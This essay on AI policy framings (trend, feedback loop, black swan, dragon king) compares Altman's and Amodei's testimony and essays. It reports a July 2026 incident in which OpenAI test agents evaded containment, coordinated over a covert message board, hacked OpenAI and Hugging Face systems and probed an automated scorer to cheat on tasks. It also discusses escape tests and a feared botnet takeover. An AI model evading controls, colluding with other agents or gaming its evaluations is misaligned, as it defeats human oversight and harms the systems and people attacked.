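# How AI policy camps choose between predictability and surprise when they describe AI risk

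## Trend, feedback loop and black swan as descriptions of AI risk

People who argue about AI policy describe AI risk in three main ways. Some treat it as a trend that researchers can plan for by measuring how quickly AI systems improve and extending the curve. Some treat it as a feedback loop, in which AI helps build better AI and change speeds up until something extreme happens. Others expect a shock that nobody can foresee, which they often call a black swan. Each description is a *framing*, a choice to treat AI as a particular kind of risk, and each makes some policies look natural and others odd. Developers, their critics, campaigners and regulators all use framings, sometimes several at once.

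An incident in July 2026 fits all three descriptions. The AI company OpenAI was testing several models on cybersecurity tasks. The models ran as agents, programs that plan and use tools over many steps on their own, and the company meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models got around those controls and compromised parts of its research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, about 1,200 agents used a covert message board and 700 of them took part in the attack.

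*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2026), treated the attack as foreseen. IST had run exercises in April and June 2025 about a loss of control at an AI laboratory, and had concluded that monitoring lagged well behind the models. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) also described years of warnings from safety researchers and policy analysts. IST noted OpenAI's disclosure that earlier models had run into the same obstacle in the test environment and given up. This detail lends itself to describing the risk as a trend, in which successive models get further against the same barrier and sooner or later one gets past it.

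The timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* can be described as a feedback loop, in which more agents found more tricks and those tricks drew in more agents. Agents that were stuck on their tasks found a way to contact one another, and within three hours more than 50 had joined. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task. Days later, one agent made a breakthrough and hundreds more joined the attack.

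In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the independent investigators, lists five things she got very wrong at first. She had imagined a few separate escapes but found large teams. She had thought the attack was a theft of answer keys, but most of the attacking agents were gathering information about the automated scorer. She also had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to benefit the group. Cotra expects extremely rapid advances in AI, so her surprise did not come from underrating the technology in general.

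These accounts barely contradict one another, because IST foresaw the kind of event, while Cotra failed to foresee its scale and form. Identifying the real dispute requires stricter definitions of the terms than headlines use.

### Black swans and grey swans

"Black swan" in this sense comes from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about probability. Taleb (2007) sets three conditions in *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*. The event lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. After it happens, people construct explanations that make it look predictable.

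The first condition depends on the observer. Taleb thinks the most severe misreading of his idea is the search for an "objective" black swan that is the same for everyone. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators. So the claim "AI will produce a black swan" is incomplete unless we know for whom. Taleb also counts the failure of a highly expected event as a black swan, so a sudden stall in AI progress would qualify for a person who is sure that AI will keep improving at its recent pace.

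The strict definition of a black swan excludes much of what people call one. Udland (2014), in *NASSIM TALEB*, discussed a quarterly chart of "black swan" risks published by the bank Société Générale, and pointed out that acknowledging an event as possible already disqualifies it. By that standard, an AI system escaping human control would not be a black swan to anyone who has read the decades of writing on the subject, even if it badly shocked everyone else. In a more careful black-swan framing, the claim covers a whole class of events: the decisive one will be something past experience does not point to, so no list of risks will contain it.

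That claim is hard to test. It cannot be checked before the event, and afterwards, if Taleb is right about his third condition, people will find warnings everywhere. "What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening" invites suspicion of such hindsight. IST can answer that its exercises are dated, which is a good but partial answer, because its article does not describe the scenario in enough detail to show how closely it resembled the real attack.

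The *grey swan* falls between the trend and the black swan. In an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation, an academic at Queensland University of Technology uses the term for rare, high-impact events that people can see coming but do not, or will not, prepare for. The article's example is COVID, which found the world unready even though pandemics had precedents. Its candidates for AI include terrorists with AI tools, a court ruling against the use of copyrighted training data, and a free model good enough to wipe out the profits of today's leading companies. The problem in a grey swan is neglect rather than ignorance, so more forecasting does little for people who already have the forecast and have not acted on it. If IST's account is right, the July attack was a grey swan for the laboratories.

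### Dragon kings

Didier Sornette, a physicist at ETH Zurich who has studied earthquakes and financial crashes, thinks that some of the largest shocks are partly predictable. His argument starts from the power laws found in many systems, where the probability of an event of size *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^(1+μ) and μ is a constant for the system. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, Sornette (2009) describes the standard view, which he attributes to Taleb among others, that small and large events in such a system belong to one population and have the same cause. On this view, a great earthquake is a small earthquake that did not stop, and nothing about its beginning distinguishes it from the thousands that did.

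Some extremes, however, are even larger than the power law predicts. The sizes of French cities follow such a law quite well, except for Paris, which is several times too big. When a material cracks under stress, the small cracks follow a power law, but the final rupture releases far more energy than that law predicts. Sornette calls such events dragon kings. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, define them as extreme events from a different population, produced by an amplifying mechanism that is not fully active in ordinary cases.

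In a market crash, each day's fall helps to cause the next, so large crashes are much more common than they would be if the falls were independent. Sornette illustrates this with the Nasdaq share index, which falls by 10% in a single day about once in four years, or once in roughly 1,000 trading days. If these falls were independent, three in a row would have a probability of one in a billion, which comes to one such crash in about 4 million years. Markets around the world have had many crashes of that size in recent decades.

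Sornette and Ouillon review several mechanisms of this sort. In positive feedback, growth speeds up further growth until the system reaches a limit and breaks. In herding, many traders hold the same strategy and act on it together when it succeeds. In synchronisation, parts that once moved separately become so tightly coupled that they slip together, like blocks joined by stiff springs. Systems close to such a break may show warning signs. In *Mastering Uncertainty*, Sornette (2025) lists slower recovery from small shocks, rising correlation between the parts and larger fluctuations. He adds that these signs show that a shift is approaching, but not exactly when it will happen.

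Sornette and Osorio (2010), arguing against Taleb in *Prediction*, call the dragon king a "frontal refutal" of the claim that black swans characterise most systems. Sornette and Ouillon call the black-swan view dangerous, because if catastrophes are pure surprises, no one can be responsible for them. That is a fair warning to an AI company that describes its own accident as unforeseeable. But people who say they can read the warning signs also have an interest in such signs existing.

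Sornette reports that his group gave public warnings before the American housing peak of 2006 and before large falls on the Chinese stock market. Taleb's criticism that people explain such events only afterwards doesn't apply to forecasts published in advance. But Sornette is reporting his own successes, and they mean little unless we also know how many false alarms there were. Sornette and Ouillon call the field "very delicate and difficult", partly because data on extreme events are scarce.

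Sornette and Taleb are also partly discussing different things, since Sornette's claim is about how an event comes about and Taleb's is about what an observer knew. The same crash can be a dragon king to a physicist who monitors the market and a black swan to a pension fund that does not. They draw opposite conclusions from feedback loops. Sornette thinks they can give warning of an event, while Taleb lists them among the reasons the modern world is unpredictable, because they turn small causes into arbitrary effects across the planet. Proof that AI development feeds on itself therefore would not settle whether anyone could predict the outcome.

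### Trends, and some AI vocabulary

To extrapolate a trend is to assume that whatever produced the past measurements will go on producing new ones in the same way. Sornette and Osorio give the simplest mathematical case:

*r*(*t*) = β*r*(*t* − 1) + ε(*t*)

If today's value is a fixed fraction β of yesterday's plus random noise ε, the best forecast for tomorrow is β times today's value. Such forecasts are optimal, or close to it, as long as there is "no change of regime", meaning here that β stays the same. Past values alone cannot guarantee that it will. For example, a turkey that a farmer feeds every morning has its longest run of reassuring data on the day before Thanksgiving, just before it is killed.

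The best-known AI trends concern *frontier models*, those at or near the highest general capability of their time. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its output fits a huge body of examples, and *training compute* is the amount of calculation this takes. Some laws impose duties above a threshold of training compute. A *scaling law* is a measured relationship between a model's average error and its compute, data and size. In its usual form, each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the avoidable part of the error by about the same proportion.

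The feedback framing rests on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and those systems then do the research better. Even with such a loop, progress can stay steady or slow down if each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Researchers still dispute the measurements that would show whether progress will speed up.

### Five things one might predict

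Whether AI is predictable depends on what one is trying to predict. There are at least five possibilities, and participants in the debate often don't say which they mean.

Average model error is the most regular because it pools an enormous number of individual guesses. Sornette and Osorio offer a comparison with the air in an office, where each of some 10²⁵ molecules follows a chaotic path, yet pressure, volume and temperature follow a simple law, *pV* = *nRT*. Much that can't be predicted in detail is similarly orderly at a coarser level.

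Specific capabilities are harder to predict than average performance. A developer may know that the next model will make fewer errors on average without knowing whether it will find a security flaw that the last one missed. A small gain in overall quality may separate a model that fails at a task from one that succeeds, as with the earlier OpenAI models that gave up at the barrier.

Predicting harmful behaviour also requires predicting what a model will do with its capabilities. Someone who had correctly predicted that OpenAI's models could break into outside systems would still have needed to predict that they would do so during a test, in a group, and largely to learn about a scorer. Cotra already knew of the break-in when she began, but she was still wrong about its purpose.

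Social effects also depend on people, who respond to forecasts. Taleb observes that the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami would have done less damage if people had expected it, because the coast would have had a warning system and fewer residents. A sound public warning about AI could therefore turn out false because people acted on it and prevented the harm.

The timing of an event can be unknown even when everything else about it is known. A safety team might be confident that some model will break out of a test environment but not know whether it will happen next month or in three years. Sornette says his warning signs also leave the timing uncertain.

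Success in predicting one of these things lends little support to claims about another. A developer who says that AI progress is predictable and a critic who says that AI is unpredictable can both be right, because the developer may be thinking of average error and the critic of behaviour or social effects.

### From a framing to a policy

Even a correct framing of a risk does not determine what a government should do about it. Charles Perrow, a sociologist, argued in 1984 that complex technological systems will have what he called "normal accidents" even under flawless management. He concluded that society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's description to the July attack but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It recommends accepting that such incidents will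 happen, building the capacity to respond, and not reflexively prohibiting whole categories of experiment.

The description is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from other premises, which the think tank states openly. It holds that society can decide that accepting a normal accident is better than rebuilding the technology, and that failures teach people how to prevent later ones. Other framings also need extra premises like these.

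| Framing | Policy people usually draw from it | Premise they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | Prepare safeguards for the level the curve will reach | The regime will not change, and harm follows the measured quantity closely enough to leave time to act |
| Feedback loop | Watch for warning signs, and slow down when they appear | The signs come early enough, and waiting would make the damage hard to undo |
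| Black swan, with restraint | Hold back until developers show that a system is safe | The worst outcome is irreversible, and the burden of proof lies on developers |
| Black swan, with resilience | Build the capacity to absorb and repair harm of any form | Society survives the first shock in a state to recover |
| Black swan, with freedom to experiment | Let many people try many things | Single failures stay small, and the burden of proof lies on those who would restrict |

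The think tank's argument depends mostly on accidents being reversible. Its model is the Morris worm of 1988, which a graduate student released as an experiment and which disabled some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time. System administrators stopped it, and the shock led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team, at Carnegie Mellon University. Learning from failure is sensible advice for accidents like this one, but it does not apply to an accident that leaves nobody able to learn from it. The camps disagree about whether AI could cause such an accident.

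The same essay is weaker on lead time. In the history it recounts, officials announced the response team five weeks after the worm, but the international network around it took until about 2005 to build. The think tank concedes that society does not have most of two decades this time. Responding after the fact works only if the responders are ready before a worse incident arrives, and the claim that "accidents are normal" gives no estimate of when that will be.

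Taleb has a thought experiment that bears on the burden of proof. A legislator forces airlines to fit locked, bulletproof cockpit doors, and the law takes effect on 10 September 2001. The next day's attacks never happen. The airlines complain about the cost, the public thinks the doors are a waste of money, and the legislator loses office. If supporters of a safety rule must first prove that the harm will occur, a rule like this never passes, because only the attack itself could prove it. If the airlines must instead prove that their planes are safe against every imaginable attack, they install the doors, but also many measures against attacks that nobody would have attempted.

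## What AI company leaders say in public and what they tell legislators

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has argued both sides of this burden-of-proof question. In May 2023, he asked the US Senate for an agency that would license powerful AI models. In May 2025, when a senator asked him about heavy-handed prior approval by the government, he called it disastrous. His description of AI changed much less than his policy, since both times he expected models to become more powerful gradually. His record is therefore a useful check on whether the way someone describes AI leads to the policy they support.

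### The case for releasing AI in steps

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, argues for a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI proposed to release successively more powerful models and learn from how people used them, which it calls *iterative deployment*.

The argument for early release is that people and institutions come to understand a technology by using it, so releasing it early gives them time to adapt the economy and write rules. Mistakes come to light while the models are weak and the stakes are low, and the lessons carry over because each model resembles the last. OpenAI wants to avoid "one shot to get it right" scenarios, where there is no chance to correct mistakes after the first serious trial of a very powerful system. Altman made the same point to senators in May 2023,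 saying he thought that building such a system in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once" would not go well (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

OpenAI's reason for learning by release is that AI is hard to predict. It says "most expert predictions have been wrong so far", which makes it very hard to plan everything in advance. A company that could foresee every misuse of a model could deal with them all before release and would learn little from the public. At its strongest, the gradualist case assumes only that progress is smooth, with each model somewhat more capable than the one before, but smooth progress doesn't tell anyone what people will do with the next model.

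OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts this with a "discontinuous world", in which AGI arrives in one jump. In that world, safety work means practising for that moment and treating today's systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to call for. OpenAI now says this outlook led it to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, disputes this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argues that GPT-2's gradual release already followed the iterative approach. On OpenAI's account, its caution in 2019 came from a mistaken view of how AI progresses. If Brundage is right, caution and gradual release went together from the start, and the company doesn't have to choose between them.

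Even small steps can have irreversible effects. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of current AI who testified beside Altman in 2023, gave senators an example. About a month after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI released plug-ins for ChatGPT, and outsiders soon built AutoGPT, a program that gave the model direct access to the internet and let it write source code. Marcus thought the security consequences could be drastic and hard to predict. Gradual release did reveal this use early, as it is meant to, but OpenAI could not recall AutoGPT because it was open-source software. Gradual public release also doesn't address what models do before release. The Hugging Face attack, for example, began in a test inside the company.

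OpenAI also allowed that the steps might not stay small. It wrote in the 2023 essay that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and that it expected the final stages to be fast even if the start was slow. In that case, it wanted developers to coordinate on slowing down at critical junctures, and it said the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models. OpenAI therefore paired a feedback framing with a restrictive policy from early on.

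Altman returned to the fast stage in June 2025 in an essay called "The Gentle Singularity", which opens by claiming that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". In *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had helped popularise the term "singularity" in 2005. He predicted human-level AI around 2029 and expected AI to accelerate until people and computers essentially merged around 2045 (Fortune, 2026).

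Despite that opening, Altman's tone was calm. Maginative's *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring* quotes him as writing that "most of the path in front of us is now lit". He proposed first to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, and then to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in anyone's hands. In 2023 OpenAI had treated a fast final stage as a reason for developers to coordinate on slowing down. When Altman announced two years later that the takeoff had begun, his plan did not include that advice.

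In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi objected that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. That objection depends on a view of the default that Altman does not share. The narrower complaint, that he adopted the feedback framing but kept the trend framing's policy, is easier to defend. The Hugging Face incident did not visibly unsettle him. Fortune reported that he said in late July 2026 that, for the first time in over a decade, he was thinking about what comes after superintelligence.

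### Altman before the Senate

In May 2023 Altman raised licensing himself in his opening statement to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, where he suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capabilities. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes a looser version, "licensing or registration requirements", along with internal and external testing before release. Registration only requires a developer to tell the government what it is doing, whereas an agency can refuse a licence.

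Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness which rules they would make if they were in charge. Altman wanted a new agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape onto the internet, and outside experts would audit the results. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for the approach to AGI, which "may take a long time", and not for what models could already do.

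Altman was vaguer about the danger when he testified to the Senate than he had been in writing. In an essay three months earlier, OpenAI had promised to operate as if the risks were existential. At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman replied about jobs and said their future was very difficult to predict. He said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" only after Marcus remarked that he had not named his worst fear. This testimony is evidence against the suspicion that Altman played up the danger for legislators, at least on that day.

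His statement of May 2025, which he submitted to the Senate Commerce Committee, is much more confident about trends. The official record, Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), prints it in full. Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the scaling laws behind such gains are "incredibly precise over many orders of magnitude". In symbols, with *I* for intelligence, *R* for resources and *k* for a constant:

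*I* ≈ *k* log *R*

On its own, this relationship is a weak argument for investment. If each equal gain in intelligence requires a tenfold increase in resources, each gain takes ten times as many additional resources as the one before. Altman therefore adds a second claim, that the social and economic value of steadily rising intelligence is "super-exponential". If value were merely exponential, *V* = *e*^(*cI*), then substituting the first formula (with natural logarithms) would give *V* = *R*^(*ck*), a fixed power of spending. Super-exponential value eventually outgrows any such power, so enough extra spending always pays off. But scaling laws describe model error precisely, while the case for investment depends on value, for which the statement gives no measured curve. Altman introduces the claim about value with "We believe".

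Another of his trends is less exact than it sounds. He wrote that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, citing a 150-fold fall in price between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. At the stated rate, the price would have fallen only about 20- to 30-fold over that period. Prices did fall, but anyone planning by that rate would have overestimated the mid-2024 price by a factor of at least five.

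Altman used such trends to forecast useful AI agents in 2025, possible scientific breakthroughs in 2026 and robots in the physical economy in 2027. He was also confident that AGI would arrive during President Trump's time in office. His co-founder Greg Brockman had told the Senate in 2016 that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away, a range consistent with Altman's forecast. Altman wrote that "infrastructure is destiny", and his main policy requests were for data centres, energy, chips and legal clarity.

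Altman's best-known answer that day was to Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, who asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union and create a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman said it would be disastrous, and went on to talk about data, chips and infrastructure. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarised this as a rejection of proposals to make developers vet their systems before release. That is broader than what Cruz asked, because a law can require a company to test its models without making it wait for official permission. Shortly afterwards Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, and Altman said no: "I think some policy is good." He also agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation should depend on the level of risk.

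Altman therefore reversed himself on licensing, though he did not go from supporting regulation to opposing all of it. Requiring a licence from an agency that tests models is a form of prior approval, and in 2025 he did not offer Cruz a lighter form that he would accept. The reversal is harder to explain because in 2023 he had reserved licensing for the approach to AGI, which he now expected in less than four years.

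### Amodei's extrapolation

Two months after Altman's first appearance, the same Judiciary subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, called AI progress "predictable". He reasoned that one can roughly measure a system's power by multiplying the number of chips that train it, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two to five times a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling about once a year.

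Multiplied together, these rates give growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or about 180 to 8,000 times over three years. How predictable the future of AI seems depends partly on the units. Expressed as multiples, the three-year estimates are far apart, so growth is only loosely predictable. On Altman's logarithmic scale the same uncertainty looks modest, because the low estimate is 2.3 tenfold steps and the high one is 3.9.

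Amodei then applied the trend to biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts on whether AI could supply the expert knowledge missing from textbooks and search engines. Existing systems could fill in some of the difficult steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". A "straightforward extrapolation" two to three years ahead suggested a substantial risk that AI would fill in all the missing pieces, unless developers and governments put safeguards in place. In the spoken version, which appears in Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, Amodei left out the condition about safeguards.

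Amodei's forecast was better than most because it named a harm and a period, July 2025 to July 2026. But it was less straightforward than he suggested. His written testimony describes models' biological skill at one time, in coarse terms, with more detail available in private briefings. Senators saw a trend in computing inputs, but no trend in biological skill that they could extrapolate themselves. The forecast is also hard to score because it applied only if safeguards were not put in place. If no attack happens, the safeguards may have worked, so the fair test would be what models can do with the safeguards removed.

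Amodei illustrated AI progress by saying that two years earlier, people thought it absurd that an AI system might tell a good joke. Although the example is good evidence of rapid progress, it does little to show that anyone can foresee particular abilities, since most people evidently failed to foresee this one.

He asked Congress to make developers pass safety tests at checkpoints during training and again before release. He acknowledged that such standards could cause a substantial slowdown and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He also wanted tighter control of the chip supply and stronger protection of trained models against theft, partly to give America enough of a lead to impose strict rules at home.

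Amodei wrote that it was not easy to understand all of an AI system's bad behaviours "without broadly deploying it to users". This seems to undercut his testing proposal, because tests before release will miss any faults that appear only afterwards. It is consistent with his claim that the growth of capabilities is predictable, since here he was discussing behaviour. He sensibly concluded that the government should also fund research on measurement, and suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as the agency in charge. Still, a pass would have given the public less information than his comparison with cars and airplanes implies.

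The table sets these statements side by side. It includes Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, who testified with Altman in 2025.

| Date | Speaker and audience | Framing | What the speaker treats as predictable | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | OpenAI, to the public | Gradual progress, with a possible feedback loop late on | That progress will probably continue, but not its details | Release in steps, audits, perhaps later limits on compute growth |
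| May 2023 | Altman, to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Gradual progress towards very powerful systems | That models will become more powerful, but not their effect on jobs | Licensing agency, tests before release, independent audits |
| July 2023 | Amodei, to the same subcommittee | Trend | Growth in inputs, and from it biological capability in two to three years | Mandatory tests, secure chips and models, research on measurement |
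| May 2025 | Altman, to the Senate Commerce Committee | Trend | Gains from scaling, falling costs, AGI by the end of Trump's term | Infrastructure, energy and some rules, without heavy-handed prior approval |
| May 2025 | Smith, to the same committee | Trend, mostly in the economy | Demand for electricity and skilled labour | Faster permits, training and exports, without preapproval |
| June 2025 | Altman, to the public | Feedback loop in a gradual tone | Most of the path to superintelligence | Alignment, then cheap and wide access |

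### State laws

When Cruz asked about prior approval, he also cited a state bill, California's SB 1047 on the safety of large AI models, and compared it to a motor-vehicle office for registering them. (The legislature passed the bill in 2024 and the governor vetoed it, though Cruz said it had been overwhelmingly defeated.) Smith answered that the country must be very careful to avoid preapproval requirements, "including at state levels", because they would slow innovation. Michael Intrator, whose company CoreWeave rents out computing power for AI, warned that a patchwork of rules would cause friction. Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD agreed with Altman.

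None of the four used that exchange to ask Congress to override state laws, a policy known as pre-emption. Intrator's complaint is a natural argument for it, since a single federal law would end a patchwork, whether that law was strict or lax. A company could want rules that are both uniform and demanding, which is roughly what Altman had described in 2023 with a national licensing agency.

The objections to state rules also had little to do with any framing of AI risk. Smith and Intrator talked about delay and cost, and they could have said the same whether they thought the danger was a trend, a feedback loop or a black swan. The only forecasts were commercial, such as the estimate in Smith's written statement that the United States would need half a million new electricians over the next decade.

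### Audience, evidence and interest

In 2023, Amodei asked for a rigorous battery of tests before release, both in speech and in writing. When Altman defended iterative deployment to the Senate that year, he used the argument OpenAI had already published. In 2025 he claimed that scientists were two or three times more productive with AI, and he repeated the claim in his essay the next month. His answer on licensing is the difference that needs explaining.

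The audience changed between the two hearings. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) noted that another party was now in power, and *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential. In both hearings, Altman tended to agree with whoever was asking. When Senator Lindsey Graham proposed an agency that could take away a company's licence in 2023, Altman said "we'd be enthusiastic about that". In 2025, he agreed with Cruz that requiring approval would be dangerous, and then with Schatz that policy was needed.

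This explanation has limits. Altman proposed licensing in 2023 before any senator had asked about it, and he repeated the proposal to Kennedy, who had just said that Congress might regulate AI badly out of ignorance. Witnesses also did not have to agree with the senators. Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying at the same hearing, told Graham that she did not think the country needed a new agency, and she kept to that position when he pressed her.

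Altman himself gave Schatz an explanation that came closer to relying on evidence. He said he had become more afraid that regulation could go too far "as I have learned more about how the world works". Learning is a legitimate reason to change one's view, and OpenAI had learned a good deal from two years of wide use. Altman told senators, for example, that ChatGPT invented far fewer facts than it had at launch. Competition had changed too. He thought America's lead over China was "not a huge amount of time", and a small lead makes any delay matter more.

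But Altman did not tell Schatz what he had learned or which rule he had learned it from. A new view of AI progress cannot explain his change of position either, because OpenAI was already calling the first AGI a point on a continuum three months before he asked for licences. Concern about China is not enough to explain it, since Amodei had cited the need for an American lead as a reason for strict standards at home. Some of what Altman had learned was also a reason for caution. He told Senator Bernie Moreno that people had begun in recent months to rely on AI for emotional support, and that this needed careful watching. It was an unplanned social effect of a product with more than 500 million weekly users.

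OpenAI's commercial stake had also grown. By May 2025 it was building data centres under the Stargate project, a planned investment of $500 billion, and a government that could delay a new model could also delay the return on that money. thezvi guessed in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. That may be right, but business interest is an unreliable explanation because it also fits his earlier support for licensing. A licence would have been easier for OpenAI to obtain than for a smaller rival. Altman told Kennedy in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, but a chief executive can want the company to succeed without owning shares in it.

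Altman's audience and commercial interests both changed between the two hearings, so the record cannot show how much each contributed to his change in position. It gives less support to the idea that new evidence about AI risk changed his mind, because his forecast had moved towards the conditions under which he once wanted a licence. Amodei's request is harder to explain by commercial interest alone, since he told Congress that the standards he wanted might slow the whole industry, including Anthropic. But strict testing could still suit a company that already used safety as a selling point.

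## Why some developers turned from trends to feedback loops in 2026

Between June and November 2026, Amodei published three essays on AI policy, asking for stricter limits each time. He based the first mainly on a trend, and the second and third on a feedback loop and fears raised by the Hugging Face attack. He gives reasons in each essay, so readers can check whether his policy changed because his view of the risk changed.

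### From disclosure to testing

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* treated AI's capabilities as predictable and the form of its risks as much less so. He wrote that scaling laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities", although the laws cover only average error. He added that another year or two of scaling would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

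According to Amodei, Anthropic could see in 2023 and 2024 that AI might help people make biological weapons or threaten humanity by acting on its own, but it did not know how these dangers would first appear or how to test for them. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the main danger. Amodei had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. He wrote that when the company sets a rigid list of requirements for future models, the ones that matter little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list.

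Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Developers would disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Legislators could later use this information to write better-targeted rules.

By June 2026 Amodei thought the danger had become concrete. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had convinced him that frontier models were a real threat to cybersecurity, and he thought biological risks might soon follow. He now wanted rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Outside experts would test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026),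 he wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make such testing mandatory.

He moved from disclosure to testing because of evidence about what form the risk takes, though the trend itself had not changed. That is a sensible order for making law, but it doesn't fit his own record well. In July 2023 he asked Congress for mandatory tests, though he now says the risks were then too unclear for such a law to work well. The June essay mentions his mixed feelings about SB 1047 but not that request. His warning about rigid lists also applies to a law that names four dangers.

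### From testing to pacing

Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked developers to slow, but not stop, the improvement of their models, which he called pacing. One reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI doing more of the work of building its successors. He feared that this loop could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. His other reason was the Hugging Face attack. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable agents that behaved just as badly might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

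In June his company, Anthropic, published *When AI builds itself*, which said recursive self-improvement was "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. His own essay that month cited the work in a footnote. By September he believed the loop had started.

Amodei's two reasons belong to different framings. The Hugging Face attack is evidence about how models behave, and has little bearing on whether AI speeds up its own development. Amodei gets from the attack to the botnet by assuming that models will keep behaving as badly while their capabilities grow. This is a trend argument, much like his 2023 forecast about biological weapons. Self-improvement makes the trend less reliable for planning, because next year's progress may be faster than last year's.

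Amodei's case for slowing down also depends on developers being able to use the extra time well, since neither reason shows that slowing down would help. A pause in 2023 "made little sense", he wrote, because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 do show faults such as deception, so researchers can learn from them, and he thinks that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. His view of the 2023 models is in some tension with OpenAI's case for gradual release, which assumed that lessons from weak models carry over to strong ones.

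Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* adds that he wanted an antitrust waiver for the second step, and that the possible agreements with China in his plan ranged from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

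The evaluators fill a gap in the June proposal, because a power to block releases would not have prevented the July attack. Amodei wanted the evaluators to examine both the finished models and how companies train them.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejected the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. This premise concerns control more than prediction, because if a law can stop the feedback loop from running away, nobody needs to know when it would have done so.

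Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the law Amodei outlined, which would cover only frontier companies. They would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as release. An agency would also set capability thresholds and could stop models that crossed them without matching gains in safety. Amodei preferred this to a cap on computing power but proposed no values for the thresholds. Letting an agency set them is one way to address his complaint that laws written in advance list the wrong things.

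The speed limit targets full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor with no human involvement. Amodei says today's models cannot do this but may be able to soon. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. The agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

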